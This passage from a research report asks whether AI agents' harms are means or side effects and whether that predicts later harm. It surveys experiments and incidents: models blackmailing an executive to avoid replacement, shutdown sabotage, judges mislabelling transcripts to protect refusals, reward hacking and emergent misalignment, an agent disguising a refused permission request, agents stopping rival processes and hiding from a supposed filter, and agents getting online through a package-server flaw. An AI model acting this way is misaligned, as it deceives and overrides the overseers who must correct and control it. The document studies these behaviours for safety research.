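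Closeness is a serious problem for a doctrine that permits or forbids acts according to the agent's intention, but it is less serious for prediction, because an observer can ask about each result separately. If A cares only about preventing restoration, it will ignore a surviving copy that nobody can read and may attack an administrator's account that still allows a restore. The agent that cares about the console will ignore even a readable copy unless the staff notice it. We can make these predictions without deciding whether either agent intended to destroy the data.

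### What the blackmail experiments varied

Experimenters can run the same AI model many times from the same starting point and change one fact, which courts cannot do with people. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in this way. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company, where emails showed that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. The experimenters wrote the emails to suggest that blackmail was the only way to stop him.

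The experiment varied two possible motives for blackmail. In some versions, the model faced replacement. In some versions, it also had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. When there was no conflict, the emails described the replacement model as having the same goals. Each blackmail rate comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Threat of replacement and goal conflict | Threat of replacement alone |
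|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model blackmailed anyone when the experimenters removed both the goal conflict and the threat to the model. Anthropic reported the effect of a goal conflict alone in a different scenario, in which the model could leak secret blueprints to a rival company. GPT-4.1 leaked them in 99% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 57%.

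These experiments varied the models' apparent reasons for causing harm while keeping the harm itself the same. They are good evidence that the blackmail served some purpose, because models that blackmailed by accident or from habit should have done it in the control runs too. They also suggest that the purpose differed between models. GPT-4.1 seems to have needed a conflict with its assigned goal before it would blackmail the executive, whereas Claude Opus 4 usually did so without one.

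It is harder to say what Claude Opus 4 was trying to achieve. When there was no goal conflict, some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others distrusted the claim that the new model had the same goals, or reasoned that their own shutdown must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of these. An agent that wants to survive might send the same threat as one that wrongly thinks it is protecting its employer, but the two would respond differently to proof that the replacement was better.

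*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. They think Anthropic's safety training at the time had too few examples of models using tools, so Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from fiction and other text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, an observer would need to know both which character the model was playing and what that character wanted.

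They also found that training can hide the evidence. After training on scenarios similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misbehavior on a test that resembles a model's training is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on reasons worked better than training it on behaviour alone. They first trained it on examples in which an AI declined to do harm in scenarios similar to those in three tests, and its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their ethical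 dilemmas.

### Changing the consequences of a label

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, came closer to a counterfactual test of means. They asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an operator's instruction, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was always "non-compliant". They kept the transcripts the same and changed what the models read about how the labels would be used.

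In the standard version, transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used as examples of what future models should not do, so a truthful label would help train away the refusals. In the reversed version, transcripts labelled compliant would be used that way. A third version mentioned no consequence.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls in the standard version, 16.7% in the reversed version and 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. The wrong labels seem to have been a means of protecting the refusals, because reversing the consequence should have made little difference if the judges had merely misread the transcripts.

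The remaining errors may have occurred because, when the prompt mentioned no consequence, judges often argued that an ethical refusal complied with some higher rule. Lynch and colleagues then stated that any refusal counted as non-compliant. In the standard version, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its answers now had no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one.

The researchers also let judges decline to label a transcript, under the original, looser rule. This resembles offering Agent B a spare volume, because a judge that only objected to the task could now avoid it without lying. Most Claude judges usually declined, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. These errors almost disappeared when the researchers reversed the consequence.

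The transcripts concerned values that Claude models often defend, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models do not show that those models would be honest about everything. The task was also unusually easy to test, because each call was a single decision and the experimenters could change one sentence. After a real deletion, an operator might not have a complete record of what the agent had read, and would find it harder to change one fact without changing others.

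### The dispute about shutdown

Experimenters can also disagree about what a successful counterfactual test shows. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Some readers took this as a sign that the model wanted to survive.

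In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team re-examined the experiment. They found from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model was trying to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main task, and that it often suspected the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. When the team made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied when the shutdown was due only after they had finished the problems. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour more simply than a drive to survive.

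This is good evidence that the models resisted shutdown as a means of finishing the task, but it does not make the resistance an accident. In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that this was the original worry, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the agent off. An agent could work this out anew in every task without any lasting wish to survive.

One of the investigators replied that the source of the goal matters. If an agent resists shutdown only to finish the task in its prompt, its operators can write a better prompt, but that may not help if training has given the agent a goal that it carries from task to task. The commenter doubted that operators could anticipate and forbid every harmful means.

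A Palisade researcher later agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task, and said the group had never attributed it to a general survival motive. But the researcher added that some models still resisted under DeepMind's clearer instruction. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4 resisted in 97% of runs under a stricter instruction, up from 93%, which unclear instructions cannot easily explain. The researcher also pointed out that a long enough search can find a prompt that stops almost any behaviour, so finding one does not fully explain why the behaviour occurred.

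The two sides therefore agree that finishing the task was a large part of the motive, but disagree about how reassuring that should be. The same question arises about Agent A, which may have acted on an unusual instruction or from a general tendency to prevent correction.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which helps identify their intentions when the reasoning contains a specific plan that the model then carries out. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's internal processing. It wrote that cancelling the run would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly". It then replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, and reported that the run had succeeded. The commands alone might have looked like a mistake,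 but the written plan makes it much harder to believe that Gemini spoiled the experiment by accident.

A model's silence is harder to interpret. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, and wrote nothing to suggest that it recognised fraud. In a second run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send the misleading notice. The second run shows that the model could recognise the problem, but not whether it did so in the first run.

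Even a model's explicit statement may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that the scenario was a test. The statements were related to its behaviour, but Anthropic warned that they might not match what the model "truly" believed.

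Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's internal activity. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 internally represents some of its actions as transgressive. This is evidence of awareness and could help rule out an accident. It would not distinguish A from B, because both know they are destroying something they should not.

To tell a means from a side effect, researchers would have to determine whether the expected loss was part of what made the agent act. They might be able to do this by changing the agent's internal activity and observing whether its behaviour changes. Lynch and colleagues report a similar experiment on a different question. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, so its awareness of the test had apparently been preventing some blackmail.

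A similar experiment on the two agents could suppress each agent's representation of the staff's ability to restore the old records. A should then lose its reason to erase the volume, while B should still erase it. The researchers would first have to find a representation of that specific fact and check that suppressing it did not also remove the agent's information that the volume was full.

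## Experiments on whether motive predicts later harm

Knowing exactly why Agent A erased the backups might not help an operator predict what it will do on its next job. Bratman's account explains why an agent that intends a harm keeps pursuing it within one plan, but not how the agent will behave on a later, unrelated task. To test whether motive predicts later behavior, experimenters would have to keep a harmful act the same, change the reason for it and measure what the agent does afterwards. Language models make this partly possible, because researchers can train copies of one model on the same act in different contexts.

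### The same insecure code, requested for different reasons

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. About 20% of its answers to the main set of questions were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment* because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

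Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned to write the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. They suggested that the second model didn't because the user's request explains the insecure code without assuming bad intentions.

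This is good evidence that the apparent reason for an act affects what a model learns from it. But the teaching request also changes whether the assistant harms its user, even though the code is the same in both sets of examples. A teacher who asks for flawed code knows about the flaw, so the assistant neither deceives her nor exposes her to a hidden danger.

A later study found that the teaching model was not as harmless as it had seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a sentence about preparing materials for a class and a note that the request was for legitimate purposes, misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. The same additions had almost no effect on a model trained on secure code, so the wording alone did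 not cause the increase. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues found a larger hidden effect when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when they instructed it to format its answers as a piece of Python code. A model can therefore behave well in most settings and badly in those that resemble its training, so an operator predicting later harm has to consider where the model will work as well as why it acted badly before.

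### What the model takes from the context

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same harmful text in two roles, without training the model. They put eight pieces of bad financial or sporting advice into a prompt for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, and then asked questions on a wide range of topics. When the text appeared as an assistant's answers, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher for the financial advice and 31.6 points higher for the sporting advice. When it appeared as documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

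The documents led Gemini to give harmful answers when Liu and colleagues asked it to continue in the documents' style and attitude. With the financial advice, this instruction raised the rate of such answers from 0% to 68.0%. Gemini seems to have treated some harmful text as an example of how to behave and some only as information. Several other models showed no difference between the two presentations.

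These results suggest that the model in the teaching experiment may be learning which behaviour to continue and when, without working out anyone's motive. This explanation and the one based on motive could both be partly right, since an example of malicious behaviour could teach a model to play a malicious character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this idea with evidence that certain features of a model's internal activity correspond to misaligned characters and control the effect.

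Other researchers find this explanation incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the original talk of a "malicious persona" as vague, and studies how bad behaviour spreads through similarities in how the model represents different inputs. Researchers have also found similar patterns of activity in separately trained misaligned models, and have used a pattern from one model to suppress misalignment in another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this does not show whether the same components produce the behaviour in each model.

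### Cheating with and without permission

Training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code is an artificial setup. Developers are more likely to produce a model that engages in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not want. For example, a model can make a program exit before any tests run, so the testing software records a pass.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about such tricks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to the tricks. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward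 hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

The most informative part of the study is *inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers added an instruction during training that made the cheating acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. As in the teaching experiment, bad behaviour decreased when the apparent meaning of the act changed but the act itself did not.

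Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models often learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. The table gives results for two sizes of the Olmo model, each trained twice on synthetic documents about the cheating tricks.

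| Model and training run | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Blocking a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the test about framing a colleague, the model works as a trading assistant. It learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can invent a violation. This test accounts for most of the rise in the averages. The two runs of Olmo 32B have similar averages but behave differently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with averages across eight models and 13 training sets. They warn that measured rates also depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds.

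Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. In their experiment, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing a colleague and blocking a monitor. Some other attempts to teach models to cheat through reinforcement learning alone have produced almost no broader misalignment.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. The cheating models became broadly misaligned, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored very similarly to models that never learned to cheat.

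The researchers then tried to teach the model in advance that reward hacking was acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, kept to that view when challenged and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five trained without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the four models trained on them would have had the four highest scores only about once in 126 times.

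The model's stated view of cheating did not predict how training on cheating would change the model. Permission helped when it was in the prompt while the model cheated, but not when the model had only learned to say that cheating was permissible. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with misalignment, and they think a larger or better-designed set might work.

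Inoculation also has a drawback. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which was meant to explain the bad code and so keep it from affecting the model's behavior elsewhere. The model behaved much better without a special instruction, but it gave misaligned answers under several innocent instructions, including one to be truth-seeking. Training the model on examples it had written itself reduced this kind of problem but did not eliminate it.

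Even the direction of such results can depend on details unrelated to motive. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but that a difference in response length largely explained this recovery.

### An experiment that would separate means from side effects

These experiments show that training a model on a malicious or forbidden act can teach it different lessons from training it on the same act done with permission. But they do not compare Agent A with Agent B, since neither agent has permission to destroy the backups and both know the backups will be lost. In both the teaching control and the inoculation prompt, the model is more like a third agent, whose company has asked it to erase the volume.

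The tests used to measure later misconduct are also better at finding agents like A. Framing a colleague to gain influence and blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system both use harm as a means. Golechha and colleagues told their judge to count a response as misaligned only if it showed clearly evil intent, power-seeking, deliberate harm or something similar. A model that had become careless about deleting other people's files could pass such a test.

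For a direct comparison, researchers would train several copies of one model, each on one of four sets of examples, all containing the same erase command.

| Situation in the examples | Role of the lost backups |
|---|---|
| The agent has finished the move and has plenty of space, but staff could use the backups to undo its work | Means |
| The agent has not finished the move and needs an empty volume | Side effect |
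| A faulty listing wrongly shows that the volume is empty | Accident |
| Staff have approved the erasure because they have copies elsewhere | No loss of data |

In every set, the agent would give its reason in a sentence of similar length and tone. Without a stated reason, the erasure in the first set might look like tidying up, and the model could not learn that the loss was a means. The researchers would also have to remove openly malicious language, since the model might learn from an agent's gloating about the damage.

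They would then give all the copies new jobs, such as updating a payroll system or reorganising a website. In some jobs, staff could reverse the agent's work through a log or an administrator's account. In others, another team's files would be in the way. A program would check whether the agent had tampered with the log or account, destroyed the files or hidden what it had done. Because of the results on conditional misalignment, some jobs would have to resemble the training examples and others look quite different.

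If intention predicts later harm in the way Bratman's account suggests, copies trained on the first set should more often attack logs and accounts, while copies trained on the second should more often destroy files that are in the way. Both groups might instead cause more harm of both kinds, which would suggest that they had learned a general disregard for harm. In that case, an operator who knew only that an agent had knowingly caused a serious loss could predict its later harm nearly as well as one who also knew why.

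The experiment would need several training runs for each set, since two runs of Olmo 7B differed by 26 percentage points on one test. It would also show only what models learn from examples of harm. To find out whether an agent that has destroyed something is likely to do so again, researchers would have to group agents that haven't had this training by why they first erased something, then follow them through later jobs.

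### Incidental harm in more capable models

Operators also need to know how often agents do damage without a hostile aim, and whether this happens less often as models improve. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 provide partial evidence.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four leading coding agents 150 ordinary tasks. The agents completed 95% of them, but in 58% of all runs they completed the task and also caused damage the user had not asked for. The researchers kept only tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so these rates do not estimate everyday risk, but they do show that stronger agents still caused damage on such tasks. The share of runs that combined success with damage fell from 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 56.2% for Claude Opus 5, while the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough to be due to chance.

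The researchers call such damage a side effect, but their own example is less clear. A user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same content twice. The agent empties the source file after copying it so that nothing remains to be copied next time, which makes emptying the file a means in the sense used here. A benchmark that counts damage nobody asked for can therefore include agents like A as well as agents like B.

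In office work, more capable models from the same company often did less incidental damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Overall, 15.2% of runs included a change the user had not authorised. The rate was 17.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 7.5% for GPT-5.4, although both finished nearly the same share of tasks. Many of the changes came from guessing, as when a user asked the agent to forward an email and it chose between two with the same subject. Such a wrong guess is closer to legal recklessness than to a side effect the agent knew it would cause.

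Harm used as a means does not follow a simple trend either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents performance targets that they could often reach only by breaking a rule. In one run, an agent that needed 50 patients for a clinical trial found only 30 who qualified, so it overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others to make them qualify. Across 12 models, the rate of serious violations ranged from 0% to 62.8%. Newer models had higher rates than their predecessors in four product families and lower rates in five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance.

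Pressure to finish a task can make an agent do more harm without making it more hostile. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks they could complete only by breaking a workplace rule, such as one protecting another team's running job. Across 12 open models, adding instructions to keep going until the task was done raised violations of rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the work tools, so the agents were rarely unaware of it.

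Like B, these agents knowingly put the task ahead of something they should protect. The differences between them were much larger than the effect of the pressure. When told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke the rules in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. An operator choosing between those two models would learn more from their records on similar work than from a theory of why either breaks rules.

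### Evidence from people

People use intention to decide whom to deal with again. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, tested this with a game in which one player divided money with another. The first player chose a more or less generous option, but the split also depended on chance, so a generous choice could still lead to a selfish split. Some of the other players could then reward or punish the first player, and others could switch to a new partner.

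Decisions about switching partners depended almost entirely on what the first player had tried to do, while punishment and reward depended more on the result. This supports the idea that intention matters for prediction, because someone choosing a partner cares what that person will do next. A company deciding whether to keep using an agent is in a similar position. But the game compared intended results with results partly due to luck, not means with side effects, and it did not show that the players' predictions were accurate.

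Reoffending rates offer a rough check on whether people who harm on purpose are especially likely to do it again. For *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 1994*, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics (2002) tracked prisoners from 15 states for three years after their release. Counting arrests for any offence, police rearrested 40.7% of those who had served time for homicide, 51.5% of those who had served time for driving under the influence, and 67.5% of all the released prisoners. Only 1.2% of the homicide group were arrested for another homicide.

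Drunk drivers usually intend to get home, and they accept a risk to other people on the way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 1995 that about a third of drivers arrested or convicted for drunk driving each year were repeat offenders. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.2%, because it comes from people's past records instead of from following them forward. It also counts drunk journeys, most of which kill nobody, whereas every homicide involves a death.

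Few of the released homicide prisoners were arrested for another killing, but they were still around 50 times as likely as an average resident to be arrested for one. In the mid-1990s, American police made roughly 20,000 murder arrests a year in a population of about 260 million, which over three years comes to about 0.02% of the population. Much of the difference may reflect characteristics that the homicide prisoners shared with other former prisoners, so it does not measure the effect of having intended a death.

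The two groups are hard to compare. People convicted of homicide usually serve long sentences and come out at an age when people commit fewer crimes, and parole officers may watch them more closely. Courts rarely imprison people for a first drunk-driving offence, so the drivers in the study were more likely than most drunk drivers to have a record already. The groups also differ in their opportunities to reoffend, since a person may drive every day but seldom be in the kind of conflict that leads to a killing. The homicide group probably included some people who had not meant to kill.

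A fairer comparison would match people by age, previous record, time served and supervision. It would also separate those who killed to get something from those who knowingly accepted that someone would die. Even then, the results might not carry over to AI agents, because a model does not age between jobs and a company can run thousands of copies of it the day after an incident.

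## Incidents involving AI agents in use

Developers and outside evaluators have begun to publish accounts of damage that AI agents did while working on assigned tasks. These incidents were not controlled experiments, so both the harm and the reason for it vary from case to case. But the accounts often describe what an agent did after the first damage, which short tests rarely capture.

Usually nobody can rerun an incident with the harm removed, so we have to judge whether the harm was a means or a side effect from what the agent wrote at the time and what it stood to gain.

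### Severe incidents with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The table sorts some of the incidents described in the model's April 2026 system card, including a few that happened during tests.

| What the model did | Who or what it harmed | Role of the harm |
|---|---|---|
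| Asked to end one evaluation job, it ended all jobs of that kind | Colleagues who lost their runs | Side effect or accident, depending on whether it foresaw the loss |
| While preparing code for a colleague, it posted the code on a public page | The company, whose internal material leaked | Side effect or accident |
| After breaking out of a closed-off test computer as instructed, it also described its method on obscure public websites | Anyone whose systems a reader might attack | Publishing was a means of showing its success; the danger from readers was a side effect if it foresaw it |
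| When a safeguard refused it extra permissions, it disguised the request and tried again | The safeguard, had the attempt worked | Means |
| Having come across an answer by a forbidden method, it made sure its own answer was not too accurate | The user, who could not tell that it had seen the answer | The breach was an accident; misleading the user was a means |

None of these incidents suggests that the model wanted harm for its own sake. The loss of the colleagues' evaluation jobs is the one most like Agent B's erasure. The model had specific warnings to be careful, so it may have had some idea of the risk, which would make it reckless in the legal sense. But if it believed that its command would stop only one job, the loss was an accident, although the result looks the same in both cases.

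Anthropic describes the incidents as attempts to solve a user's task by "unwanted means", a description that also covers what this report calls side effects. Ending every job was an unwanted means of ending one, but the colleagues' losses were a side effect because they did not help complete the task. Anthropic's claim is about the model's ends. The company does not believe that any version it tested would have consistently pursued a goal of the model's own, or tried to undermine the company's safeguards in general.

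The circumstances of the incidents support this reading. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access it needed for its task, or when a bug or outage stopped it from working. During training, it tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, it used the access it gained only to complete the task.

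An operator could therefore expect these agents to do the most harm when something blocks their work. This forecast is useful, but it applies equally to agents that would harm people as a means and agents that would harm them as a side effect.

### Tests of destructive actions

Anthropic built two tests for the problem. In one, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without causing damage. It has little time and cannot ask a person for guidance. Another AI model simulates the results of its commands, so they cause no real damage. The model should investigate and look for a safe solution without doing anything destructive or highly risky.

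Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe alternative. Anthropic calls this a significant improvement on all its previous models. An outside summary by hugobowne, in *Overview*, gives the rate two generations earlier as 25%. It compares this with 0.8% for Mythos Preview, the sum of the destructive and ineffective runs, so the 25% may also include both.

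For the other test, Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. It cut each record just before that point and let the model being tested choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original session.

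Anthropic extended this test for the June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, letting each model take up to eight actions and averaging over sessions from several models. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to affect more people, for example by changing a shared database instead of local code, and bypassed safeguards more often. These results come from sessions Anthropic chose because something had gone wrong. It flagged only 1–2% of sessions as destructive.

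The judge in the Mythos 5 test received the models' commands without their reasoning or commentary. It could assess how much a model had destroyed, but often not why, so it would have given Agents A and B the same score.

The tests also provide little evidence about behaviour in long sessions. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic tested an early version for 24 hours and found no sign of a consistent hidden goal. The most worrying behaviour appeared only in later internal use. Anthropic concluded that its tests had not put enough pressure on the model in long tasks on networked computers. Even with a correct account of the model's ends, the company could not predict how severe the incidents would be.

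### METR's catalogue and what it means by motive

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR includes only deliberate acts, not pure accidents.

METR scores each incident on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and *deception* is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and at the highest it resists an active investigation or an effort to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each level, using how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same thing for overreach, and how hard the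 deception would have been to discover reliably for deception.

Neither scale records whether the harm was a means or a side effect. If Agents A and B erased the same backups and hid nothing, they would probably receive similar scores.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent showed both overreach and deception. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

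We cannot infer from the 25 cases how often harm leads to concealment, because an agent can also deceive someone to overreach. Mythos Preview did this when it disguised its request for extra permissions. Someone would have to establish the order of events in each case to find out whether concealment followed from earlier damage.

The catalogue began as part of a wider assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, the headings of a criminal investigation. Here "means" refers to the harmful actions the agents could take, not to something they bring about for the sake of an end. "Motive" refers to whether they might attempt such actions, and "opportunity" to whether an attempt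 could succeed despite the safeguards.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents had the means to make these deployments highly robust.

This finding is about willingness, so it leaves open why an agent would start a rogue deployment. An agent might launch hidden copies of itself to escape human control, or to help it finish a job before a deadline. METR would count a motive in both cases, which is reasonable when assessing whether agents might try. But if staff found the copies after the job was done, an agent that had wanted only to meet the deadline would have no reason to protect them.

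### The agent that reset its email to protect a secret

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several AI agents their own email accounts and wide control over separate virtual machines. For two weeks in February 2026, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

A researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was, so the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message and suggested partial solutions. When the researcher pressed it, Ash found that it could reset the whole email account. The researcher asked for the reset, but Ash called this a "nuclear" option and kept looking for alternatives. It reset the account only after the researcher had approved twice more, and it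 lost access to its mail.

Ash harmed the owner in two ways with a single command. Destroying the message was a means of keeping the secret, and it would have deprived the owner of a record of what his agent had promised someone else. That is closer to what Agent A did to its staff. Losing the rest of the mailbox looks like a side effect, because Ash searched for a narrower solution and would presumably have used a delete button if it had one. In that respect, Ash resembles Agent B.

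We should be careful about predicting more secrecy from this incident. The researcher proposed the deletion, kept pressing for it and approved the reset, so Ash may have been trying to do what it was told. If so, we should expect it to obey the next outsider's request, whether or not it involves a secret. Shapira and colleagues also found that Ash did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone. On Bratman's account, an agent that intended to keep the secret should have checked, so either Ash's commitment was weak or it did not understand its email system.

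### Agents that stopped one another's processes

Anthropic found a different kind of conflict while monitoring Claude Mythos 5. Several copies of the model were solving maths problems, and the software sometimes started them in the same folder by mistake, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of the agents shut down the processes of those sharing their folder. They also tried to avoid being shut down by disguising their processes, creating decoys and running background programs that stopped any duplicates.

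If an agent stopped a rival to free up shared resources, its reason was like B's, and it would have had no reason to attack if the rival had moved to another machine. But if it stopped the rival to avoid being attacked, it meant to disable the rival and would have had a reason to try again if the rival restarted.

The conflict could therefore turn one kind of harm into the other without changing the agents' final goals. Each agent could keep trying to solve its maths problems while the others' responses gave it new reasons to do harm. It would be hard to tell from the commands when this happened, because an agent stops a process in much the same way for either reason.

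Some of the concealment came from a misunderstanding. Agents began to disguise their vocabulary to avoid what they took to be a safeguard, a filter that read their reasoning and shut them down for using certain words, when in fact other agents were shutting them down.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a simulated test in which agents that detected conflicting activity wrote self-replicating malware against their opponents within four hours. Anthropic observed this only once, in what it calls a slightly broken setup. Newer models such as Mythos could settle conflicts by negotiation in 98% of cases, although the systems' first response was still to attack. The ability to negotiate may limit how far such a conflict escalates, but it does not prevent the first harm.

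### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's later technical report traces the background to May. The "package server" in the table is an internal service that let the agents download software without open internet access.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
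|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent needed online files for a spreadsheet task but had no internet access. It tried to get online through the package server and failed |
| 12–13 May | Another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own |
| By 26 May | Agents got online through a flaw in the server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
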